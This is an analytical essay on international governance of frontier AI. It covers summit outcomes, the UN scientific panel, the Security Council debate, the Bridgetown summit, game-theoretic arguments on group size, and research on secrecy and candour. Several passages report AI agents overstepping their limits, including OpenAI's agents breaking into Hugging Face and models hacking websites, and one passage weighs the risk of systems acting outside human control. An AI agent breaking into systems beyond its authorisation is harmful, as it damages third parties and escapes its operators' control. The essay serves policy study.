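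Summits and the United Nations don't seem to have adopted any risk thresholds for frontier AI. In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, the Future Society and its partners were still asking governments for concrete thresholds in a consultation report, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set. The New Delhi declaration contains none, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still treats thresholds as an "emerging area". Governments could have agreed on thresholds in secret, but then companies could not have followed them.

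Companies' own thresholds show why a common one is difficult to set. Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's concerns a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, has a threshold based partly on whether its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-day flaws or break critical infrastructure. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other, because it might greatly increase what a moderately skilled person can do while saving an expert very little money.

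Jackson and colleagues argue that a good threshold should be quantitative and account for attackers and their targets as well as a model's test scores. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. Their only worked example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. The analyst breaks the risk into measurable parts and combines them into one estimate. The paper does not offer a definitive threshold. Much more work would be needed to produce a number that 27 governments could accept for biological weapons, where much of the evidence is secret.

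Politics probably mattered too. A government that accepts a precise threshold will be expected to act when one of its own companies crosses it. The proposals were due only three weeks after President Trump returned to office, and his administration has since opposed international control of AI.

### Did the summits produce only talk?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. That is a fair criticism of the declaration, because the participants mostly took note of voluntary projects.

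The earlier summits produced more, including a shared scientific assessment, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and that a first version came out for Seoul. Ministers at Seoul resolved to support further reports. Such an assessment gives governments with different policies a common account of the evidence, so they can at least argue about what to do rather than what is happening. But ministers can't use it to determine whether a particular new model is dangerous, and it is limited to evidence that its writers can publish.

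The wording on severe risks was another real result. All five members of the Five Country Ministerial signed it, and companies will learn more about these governments' concerns from it than from their 2026 Sydney communiqué.

Summits also gave governments and companies a date by which to announce something. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute a week before Bletchley, and the US commerce secretary announced an American one there, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Others joined later, but eight of the eventual twenty had not kept the promise by the time *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* came out in 2025. Governments could have set up their institutes without a summit, so the summits deserve only part of the credit.

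### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The summits left out most of the world. In 2025, 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on governing AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). That August, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies open to all regions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts instead of representing their governments. They write an annual report on existing research into the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and they have no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's test results. Bengio helps to lead this panel too.

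The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss the panel's findings and their own experience. The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the resolution set it up to discuss cooperation and share lessons. It was not set up to negotiate rules. Opening the first session, Guterres said the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to the UN.

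The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain, a limit that does not apply to the Security Council. They can study criminals who use AI to attack a hospital, or an accident like the one in July, but not an army's use of the same model. This boundary is hard to apply to frontier AI because the skill that lets a model find a software flaw is equally useful to a criminal, a defender and a military hacker. The panel can examine the skill, but a government that dislikes the direction of the discussion can object that it has become military.

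The first session took place in Geneva in early July 2026. Guterres made safety the first of his four priorities, and wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. The most practical proposal on security came from Costa Rica. According to a UN transcript, its representative suggested that before the 2027 session, countries should develop shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible ways to report incidents. Compatible reporting would have been useful a few days after the Geneva session, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

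Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety, which 5Rights welcomed in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Participants discussed whether countries in a region could share computing power. None of this is an agreement on weapons, model theft or loss of control. The session did widen participation, and Guterres later claimed that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The journalist Maria Ressa, interviewed for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), was confident that the UN was the right place for a joint solution, but asked whether its members would act.

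The panel could respond to events between sessions. It called for stronger protections after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

### New York, September 2026

By September many more governments were worried. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in an interview in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that he had counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, compared with about 50 the year before. A mention is not necessarily a warning, but Gill attributed the rise to concern about models that had hacked into websites.

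On 22 September, Guterres asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new safety risks and to cooperate on testing. He wanted all countries to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight". President Trump told the same Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. He conceded that the technology would need watching closely.

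The same day, 20 countries issued a joint statement asking UN members to explore a new international institution. They wanted it to set standards, enable verification (checking by an agreed method whether a party does what it promised), and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the 20. The statement seems to be the Finnish-Norwegian call that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November. The institution could not convene states on this basis until someone settled the thresholds that ministers had first discussed at Seoul.

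Some of these governments, including Canada, Germany and Turkey, had recently backed a very different text as members of the G20. Earlier in September the United States persuaded the G20 to accept the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines under which governments should avoid creating new bodies to regulate AI. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that every G20 member had endorsed them, including China and Russia, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The two positions are just about compatible, because an institution can set standards and call meetings without regulating companies. But support for both texts suggests that a signature on a non-binding text is weak evidence of what a government will do.

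The Security Council took up AI on 23 September. Bengio spoke first, followed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The speakers largely agreed on the need for incident reporting. Bengio wanted a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a fast, accurate system to report and classify them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for international reporting.

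The definition of an incident determines what gets reported. If an incident had to involve damage to an outsider, the warning signs OpenAI saw before the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted. A broader definition would have covered those signs, but it would also cover many harmless events that someone would have to sort through.

Speaking in a public meeting, Altman also asked for private, secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance.

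Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, by contrast, expected attacks to come increasingly from proprietary systems and defences to rely more on open tools, which organisations everywhere can afford. His company had defended itself with an open model in July. But his argument is hard to reconcile with any system of thresholds, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that companies could not be left to protect the public and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart called for an international framework to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

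Kratsios left more room for cooperation than Trump had in his speech the day before. Two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, or compare test methods, without an international regulator. But press accounts of the meeting mention no resolution, and a binding one could have passed only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

### The Bridgetown summit

Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill told Goldberg that incidents of models hacking into websites had prompted the summit. The organisers did not plan to negotiate an agreement and left military uses off the agenda.

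Estimates of attendance before the event ranged from 150 to more than 250 people, some of them online. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, company executives and members of the UN panel. A senior US diplomat and Chinese experts were also due to attend, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Macron sent a video message promoting his own Paris declaration, signed earlier that month.

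Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the closing press conference he made a milder request, calling on them "to begin discussions" on one, dpa-AFX reported, which a government could do without agreeing to a framework.

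The framework would bring together safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent examiners would test advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. In his opening address, Guterres also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, so that countries could use each other's results, and for support to help countries test AI in local conditions (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements. It remains unclear who would appoint the examiners, or what would happen if a company refused them access.

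Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to turn off an AI system it has bought. She wanted the right to stop a system to be a condition of purchase. A country like Barbados has no chance to raise these issues with the ministers in a Five Eyes meeting.

Poorer countries also have trouble acting on the warnings they receive. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures Gill took from the *World Development Report 2026*. Guterres has proposed a fund to build this capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The hosts' closing declaration named no donors.

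No vote or list of signatories shows how states responded. *Berliner Zeitung* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, and nobody yet knows which other governments will formally support the call. Gill and his co-author Renata Dwan had already warned that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. That is true of some of them, since China did not sign at Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris. But both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, so a framework that asked for little might still attract them.

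Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

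## Is it easier for a few states to agree than for many?

The framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown would need the support of up to 193 governments, while the Sydney communiqué needed only five. Political scientists call diplomacy in such small groups "minilateralism", a word that Miles Kahler coined in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím made popular, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). The idea that fewer states agree more easily rests on older economic theory, which supports small groups of allies less than people often assume.

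### Who pays for what everybody gets?

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, studied collective goods, which are benefits that a group can't withhold from members who did nothing to provide them. A fix for a flaw in widely used software is one example, because anyone who runs the software can install it, no matter who paid to find the flaw. Each government therefore has a reason to let another pay.

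According to Olson, a member will pay the whole cost of something that benefits the group if its own share of the benefit is worth more than that cost. Suppose a programme to find software flaws costs 15 and is worth 100 to the whole group. If the group has five equal states, each gains 20, so any of them would rather run the programme alone than go without it. If it has 28, each gains less than 4, so none would run it alone.

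He gave three reasons why large groups do worse. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to make it worth providing the benefit themselves, and organising everyone takes more resources. In a very large group, nobody notices whether one member contributes, so members contribute only if they are individually rewarded or punished.

But states are far from equal, which changes the result. If one of the 28 states received 30 of the 100 units of benefit, it would pay the 15 by itself. The United States may well be in this position for software flaws, because its companies sell so much of the world's software. It would gain just as much from a repair if Barbados also gained. Olson conceded in a footnote that if a good is cheap enough for one member to buy alone, that member still has reason to buy it after millions of others join, although the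 group then gets far less of the good than it should. He thought such cases were trivial in practice, but they may be common among states, where one member can be thousands of times larger than another.

The drawback is that the largest member contributes more than its share. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could explain why large countries carry so much of the burden in NATO and the United Nations.

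He also cited research on committees. In one large bank, the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, and those that did not had 14. This is weak evidence that small size causes action, because the task determined the size. The bank's secretary said committees should be small when the bank wanted action and larger when it wanted opinions. The members also shared an employer, unlike governments.

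### Naím's magic number

Four decades later, Naím's *Minilateralism* proposed that negotiators invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. It put this "magic number" at about 20 for trade, because the G20 accounted for 85% of the world's economy, and about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters emitted 75% of greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation, the number was 21. Other countries could join a deal later if they accepted its rules.

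Falkner (2015) found that proposals for small climate clubs had moved from the margins of the debate to its centre.

Naím chose countries for their influence on the problem, whether or not they got on, so his proposal is not an argument for meetings of like-minded states. His nuclear group included every recognised and de facto nuclear power. By the same test, a frontier AI group would start with the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, and would probably leave out New Zealand. The Five Country Ministerial and the G7 both fail this test because China belongs to neither.

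*Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, criticized Naím and the bloggers who answered him for all but ignoring law and norms. Naím's evidence is also dated. He argued that large negotiations had stopped producing major agreements in the 1990s, but in 2015 almost every country adopted the Paris climate agreement. This was possible partly because each country could set its own target, which suggests that the number of states affects how much an agreement demands more than whether states can reach one.

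### The veto arithmetic

Simple arithmetic seems to strongly support small groups. Under a consensus rule, a single refusal blocks a text. If each of *n* states independently accepts the text with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them accept is 0.95ⁿ.

| States | Example | Chance that all accept | Acceptance each state would need for a 77% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Five Country Ministerial | 77% | 95% |
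| 7 | G7 | 70% | 96.4% |
| 28 | States that signed at Bletchley | 24% | 99.1% |
| 193 | UN General Assembly | 0.005% | 99.87% |

Olson also pointed out that when a decision must be unanimous, any member can demand most of the gain in return for its consent. Since every member can try this, the group may end up with nothing.

The calculation is misleading as a forecast because it assumes that states decide independently and are equally likely to accept. In practice, states watch their allies and regional neighbours. If all 193 decided in ten blocs, each accepting with probability 0.95, the chance of agreement would be 60%. Some states are also more reluctant than others. A group of five in which four members accept with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5 succeeds only 48% of the time, while a group of twelve states at 0.95 succeeds 54% of the time. Keeping the group small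 therefore doesn't help much if it includes the reluctant state. Leaving out one powerful member can make a text easier to agree than leaving out dozens of agreeable ones, as Britain and Canada may have found.

Drafters also change the text during the negotiation, weakening or deleting sentences that a government can't accept until the text passes. By the arithmetic above, 87 states would all accept an unchanged text about 1% of the time, yet 87 states endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They could do so because endorsing it committed them to almost nothing on security. The rate at which large forums reach agreement therefore overstates their success.

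Nor does the calculation apply to open coalitions, or to bodies that can vote, such as the General Assembly.

### Does a larger membership make agreements shallower?

If winning over reluctant states means weakening the text, founders might do better to begin without them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) make a similar argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They noticed that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be a rational choice.

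Suppose five governments would accept four outside inspections of their AI laboratories a year, and a sixth would accept only one. If all six negotiate a common rule by consensus, they will settle on one inspection a year. If the five start alone, they can agree on four and admit the sixth once it accepts the same number. The order in which states join can therefore affect how strict the agreement is, even if the final membership is the same.

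Gilligan (2004) challenged this reasoning. The conflict between depth and breadth arises when every member must follow the same policy. If the sixth government can promise one inspection while the others promise four, they can admit it without weakening their own promises. He also pointed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, which admitted some of the most protectionist states in the world. India, for example, joined in 1948, soon after the treaty began.

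The evidence on trade suggests that both arguments may be partly right. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge used statistical models of trade between pairs of countries to test whether GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, promoted trade less as their membership grew. Their results suggest that they did. But their review of earlier work on how agreements begin found no such trade-off, and some evidence that broader agreements started out deeper. The trade-off may therefore appear as an organisation grows, or the countries that joined later may simply have had less trade to gain.

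Gilligan's solution of letting states commit to different levels would work for some AI commitments but not for others. Britain could test models more thoroughly than Kenya without either government objecting. But the solution would not work for limits on dangerous capabilities, because a company could move its work to the country with the weakest limit.

### What a large group can do

In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), Kahler argued that large negotiations can succeed when a few members take the lead. These members settle the main bargain among themselves and then bring it to everyone else, so a forum of more than a hundred states does not need a separate negotiation for each one. Small-group diplomacy can therefore happen inside a large institution as well as outside it.

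For frontier AI, the answer depends on whether the most influential governments want to lead. The United States does not. The call for a new institution came from countries such as Finland and Norway, which can organise other governments but have no leading developers of their own to restrain.

More members also bring more things to trade. Barbados, for example, wants developers to pay for the harm their agents do. Poorer countries need money for teams that respond to cyberattacks, and richer countries want reports of incidents that happen elsewhere, so a fund for response teams in return for prompt reporting could suit both. The five ministers in Sydney had less scope for such a bargain because their countries are rich and want many of the same things. But if one part of a large package fails, the rest can fail with it.

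### Barrett's treaty model

An agreement is no use if its members then leave it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett emphasised that no outside authority can enforce environmental treaties. Such a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), he proved a version of Olson's claim that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way.

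Suppose each state can choose whether to contribute to a common effort, such as strict testing that slows down its own AI companies. Each contribution takes 3.5 units of benefit from the state that makes it and gives 1 unit to every state, including the contributor.

- A state that contributes alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so it won't start.
- If four contribute, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and would do better to stop. The state that left would then get nothing, so it stays.
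- If five contribute, each gets 1.5. If one left, the other four would still gain 0.5 each and carry on. The state that left would get 4 for free, so it leaves.

An agreement among four contributors is therefore stable, but one among five is not. Each state outside the agreement gets 4 without contributing, eight times what a member gets. The number of stable contributors does not depend on how many states exist, but the share of the possible gain they achieve depends heavily on it.

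| States in the world | Total gain if four contribute | Total gain if all contribute | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 24.5 | 57% |
| 28 | 98 | 686 | 14% |
| 193 | 758 | 36,573.5 | 2% |

This table supports the Five Country Ministerial only if its members can keep the benefits of their effort to themselves, as they might with access to a restricted model. The first row, which describes a world of five states, would apply to them only in that case. If their effort benefits all of the world's roughly 193 states, they belong in the last row, however small their meeting is.

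The number of countries that can sustain an agreement also depends on the problem. Barrett found that three are too many for some problems, while even 200 are few enough for others. In the example, the stable number is the first whole number above the cost. At a cost of 1.5, only two states would stay in. At a cost of 199.5, 200 states would stay in, but each would spend 199.5 to end up 0.5 better off. So in this model, a large agreement holds together when its members gain very little from it.

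The example assumes that states are identical, that each contributes fully or not at all, and that the remaining members would stop contributing if one left. Real governments might continue at a loss, or punish the state that left in some other way. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, relaxed the second assumption and found that the stable group can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. Many broad forums work much like this, keeping their members by asking for less than full effort.

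Some tasks avoid the problem. Barrett (2016) argued in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Coordination means that each state wants to do what the others are doing. Once most countries use the same form for reporting AI incidents, a country that invents its own only makes its work harder. Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms and compatible reports is mostly coordination, so it could work among 193 states even though a burdensome limit on AI development might not. But a common form doesn't ensure honest reporting, which can harm the country that reports.

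### Some tasks need one state and others need them all

The right number of members therefore depends on the group's task. One well-informed state is enough to issue a warning, and a second with the same information adds little beyond credibility. Economists call this a "best-shot" task. Restraint in building dangerous systems is a "weakest-link" task, because protection depends on the least careful state capable of building them. If that state is outside a restraint agreement, the members gain little from it, however much it requires of them.

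Most of the four threats involve both kinds of task. With AI-enabled cyberattacks, one government or company can find a flaw and warn everyone who uses the software. The Five Eyes agencies did not need anyone else's consent to publish their warning in June. But keeping powerful attack tools from criminals requires every developer of a sufficiently capable model to cooperate, because criminals need only one model with weak safeguards. Once a developer has published a model's weights, criminals can run it themselves. Repairs fall in between. Each organisation that patches its systems protects itself and makes attacks on others a little harder, so a group of five countries can do useful work even if the rest do nothing.

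One state with the right specialists can judge whether a model gives real help to an attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons, and can warn the developer. But restraint has to cover both the few countries whose companies can build a model capable of such help and the many whose companies sell the necessary materials. An attacker can look for the least careful supplier in any of these countries. An agreement between the United States and China might cover most of the important models but leave out most of the suppliers.

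Model theft is the risk best suited to a small group. Countries don't need the thief's consent to protect model weights, so they lose nothing by leaving a suspected government out of the talks. But the group does need every country where a company keeps a copy of the weights, because a thief can target the least protected copy. If an American developer runs its model in a data centre in a sixth country, the five allies can't protect it alone. The number of members needed therefore depends on where companies store their models, and companies could reduce it by storing them in fewer countries.

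The weakest-link rule is a little too pessimistic for systems acting outside human control. An attacker can pick the least careful developer, but an accident could happen at any of them, so each developer adds to the total risk. Suppose five capable developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If three of them, all in allied countries, eliminated their own risk, it would fall to 4%, even though the other two stayed outside the agreement. But if one of those two had a 20% risk to begin with, the same effort would only reduce the total from 26% to 22%.

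Competition could shrink the gain further. Olson noted that when companies agree to restrict output to raise prices, one company outside the agreement can expand until it takes all the benefit. A careless AI developer could likewise win the customers that careful ones lose by testing for longer. It would then have more money to build larger models, and more of the world's most capable systems would belong to the developer least able to control them.

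## Do ministers say more behind closed doors?

Supporters of closed ministerial groups argue that ministers speak more frankly in them. Frankness can mean revealing what a government would accept, which makes bargaining easier. It can also mean passing on secret facts, such as evidence that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model. Ministers need privacy from the audience at home to bargain frankly, but to share secrets they must also trust everyone in the room. Meeting privately could help American and Chinese officials compromise, but neither side would be likely to share its intelligence.

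### Playing to the audience at home

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used game theory to compare public and private negotiations. In his model, voters are unsure whether their representative shares their aims. If they can watch the talks, the representative can prove loyalty by demanding more than the other side is likely to give, even at the risk of losing the deal. In private, a tough speech doesn't help the representative with voters, because they see only the result.

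An invented example shows how publicity can change a minister's choice. Suppose she can make a moderate offer, with a 90% chance of gaining her country 10, or a hard demand, with a 50% chance of gaining it 14. The offer is worth 9 on average and the demand 7, so in private she makes the offer. If voters are watching, and a firm stand earns her 3 in popularity whatever happens, the demand is worth 10 to her, so she makes it instead. Her country then gains 2 less on average, and the risk of failure rises from 10% to 50%.

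If the firm stand earned her only 1, she would still make the moderate offer. Publicity therefore does little harm when voters don't care about the subject, and they probably don't care about Costa Rica's proposal for compatible incident reports. It can do more harm on questions of sovereignty, such as whether an international body should control American AI companies.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier model, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In it, people at home are unsure how well their negotiator can judge what the other side wants. When they can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to appear more skilled than they are.

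The title plays on Woodrow Wilson's 1918 demand for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Both models support private bargaining, but neither gives governments a reason to keep the final agreement secret. Broad forums can also arrange private bargaining, and UN General Assembly delegates already do much of their drafting in private.

Opening a meeting to the public may move the bargaining to informal settings. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of negotiations in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that negotiators make this shift as formal meetings become more public, especially on sensitive subjects that divide opinion at home. Its data include the use of informal breaks. Outsiders therefore can't judge from a public session how frankly the same people talk informally.

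### Who may pass a secret on?

Under the rule of originator control, the state that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Suppose Australia learns that a foreign service plans to steal an American company's model, and tells the United States and Britain. If the company keeps a copy of the model's weights in Norway, Britain can't warn the Norwegian government until Australia agrees. When a document combines secrets from three states, all three must consent before a fourth can read it.

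The rule encourages states to share information, because they keep some control over what happens to it, but it can also delay a warning. Agencies often avoid this delay by writing a second version that leaves out the people and techniques that produced the information. A hospital can repair a software flaw without knowing whose message an agency intercepted. But readers of the second version have to take the evidence on trust, as they did with the Five Eyes agencies' warning in June.

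In frontier AI, the originator is often a company. OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from the outside investigation into the July break-in. A government that accepts a developer's test results in confidence can't freely pass them to its allies. Allies also withhold things from one another, as the United States did when it cut its allies off from Anthropic's best models.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more states learn them. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also gives the result when each recipient's chance is 0.1%.

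| Recipients | Example | Chance of a leak if each has a 1% risk | Chance of a leak if each has a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The other members of the Five Country Ministerial | 4% | 0.4% |
| 14 | The other members of the Security Council | 13% | 1.4% |
| 30 | A summit about the size of Bletchley | 26% | 3% |
| 192 | The other members of the United Nations | 85% | 17% |

Thirty careful recipients are a little safer than four ordinary ones. The calculation also treats leaks as unrelated, although a single hacked network can expose what several allies have shared. It counts states, although the risk depends more on how many people have access. A government that shows a report to ten officials takes a smaller risk than one that puts it on a system with thousands of users. Finally, the calculation leaves out the state that owned the secret. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a huge collection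 of Five Eyes documents in 2013, was a contractor for the American National Security Agency.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If the 1% is a monthly risk, there is a 38% chance that at least one of four recipients will leak the secret within a year. That risk may be acceptable for an unrepaired software flaw, since the details lose much of their value once people have installed the repair. But information that would help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous for decades.

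The largest omission is who gets the information. A warning about a planned theft defeats its purpose if it reaches the thief, which is worse than an embarrassing newspaper story. If the suspected thief belongs to the forum, it hears the warning immediately, without a leak. This is a good reason to discuss model theft only among allies, but it applies equally to groups of any size, from two members to 193.

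### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Much of the statistical evidence on candour comes from central bankers, because researchers seldom get complete records of private talks between ministers. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, began taping its meetings in the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes, but in October 1993 most members discovered that the staff had kept nearly verbatim transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new ones.

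The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction by comparing what members said before and after they learned the public would read their words.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other participants gave their views, and the voting members then voted. After 1993, participants were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after accounting for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, but their votes did not change. This supports the explanation, because votes were public throughout, so members had no new reason to vote differently.

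Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, had already measured how much disagreement in the same years did not show up in the votes. Voting members objected aloud to Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. The original article put spoken disagreement at 28% and 34%, which Meade corrected to these figures after two other economists alerted her to the error. Her correction does not mention the 2008 study, but that study also relied on classifying members' remarks, so its finding that disagreement fell is probably more reliable than any estimate of how much.

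#### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts in more detail. Their main comparison covered the four years on either side of the discovery and the 19 members serving at the time. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present a view of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks, and in the second they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

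In the discussion of interest rates, the average member spoke 29.9% more words after the discovery but made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions. Members also used 44.6% more numbers. This suggests that they delivered longer prepared speeches and debated less.

Publication may not have caused all of these changes. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions, and economic conditions changed as well. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that the prospect of publication should affect newer members more because they had more to prove.

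Newer members began to use more numbers and cover more subjects than their experienced colleagues when presenting their views of the economy, which suggests they had prepared more. In the discussion of interest rates, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer subjects and used less language associated with dissent. But the estimated probability of not dissenting rose by only about 3.5% for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of spoken dissent, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

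Hansen and colleagues weighed the better preparation against the conformity by measuring members' influence, much as a search engine ranks web pages. Members scored highly if influential colleagues later took up the subjects they had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

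Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, examined a longer period, from 1978 to 2007. The share of sentences containing words and phrases associated with reasoning rose from 14.3% before publication to 18.6% afterwards. But the rise began around August 1987, when Greenspan became chairman, and publication had no significant effect once they allowed for the chairman and other influences. Counting such phrases can't show what members decided not to say, so the result doesn't rule out Meade and Stasavage's. It suggests, though, that whoever runs a meeting can affect the discussion more than a rule about publishing the record.

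#### How much do ministers resemble central bankers?

Central bankers on the committee are unelected specialists who work within one system and share its goals. Ministers answer to voters, represent governments with different interests, and often speak from notes that officials have cleared. An audience may therefore make ministers posture, as in Stasavage's model, whereas it would make a central banker conform. Both responses make the speaker's real view harder to discover, although posturing increases open disagreement and conformity reduces it.

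Ministers are also often newcomers, as most were in Sydney. If they reacted as newer central bankers did, an audience would make them prepare more and question one another less.

The studies measured the effect of a much milder change than opening a meeting to the public. The committee still met in private, and readers had to wait five years for the transcripts, whereas a minister at a televised session has an immediate audience. The committee has 19 seats, more than the UN Security Council, and its size hardly changed, so the studies also can't show that smaller groups are more candid.

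Private conversations before a meeting also complicate the comparison. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited the other governors individually in the week before each meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they studied only the heads of the regional banks, most of whom worked far from Washington and had fewer chances to talk beforehand. Ministers have many such chances, because their officials often negotiate most of a communiqué before the ministers arrive.

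### Can an organisation that includes rivals keep secrets?

Governments do share sensitive information with large international organisations when those organisations can protect it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments often have evidence that someone has broken an international rule but withhold it for fear of exposing their intelligence sources or valuable commercial information. An organisation that can keep such evidence secure will receive more of it and can act on it without releasing it widely.

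Carnegie and Carson's book draws on interviews and on data about how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information, according to *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021), a collection of short book reviews. It applies their argument to war crimes, trade disputes, foreign investment and secret nuclear facilities.

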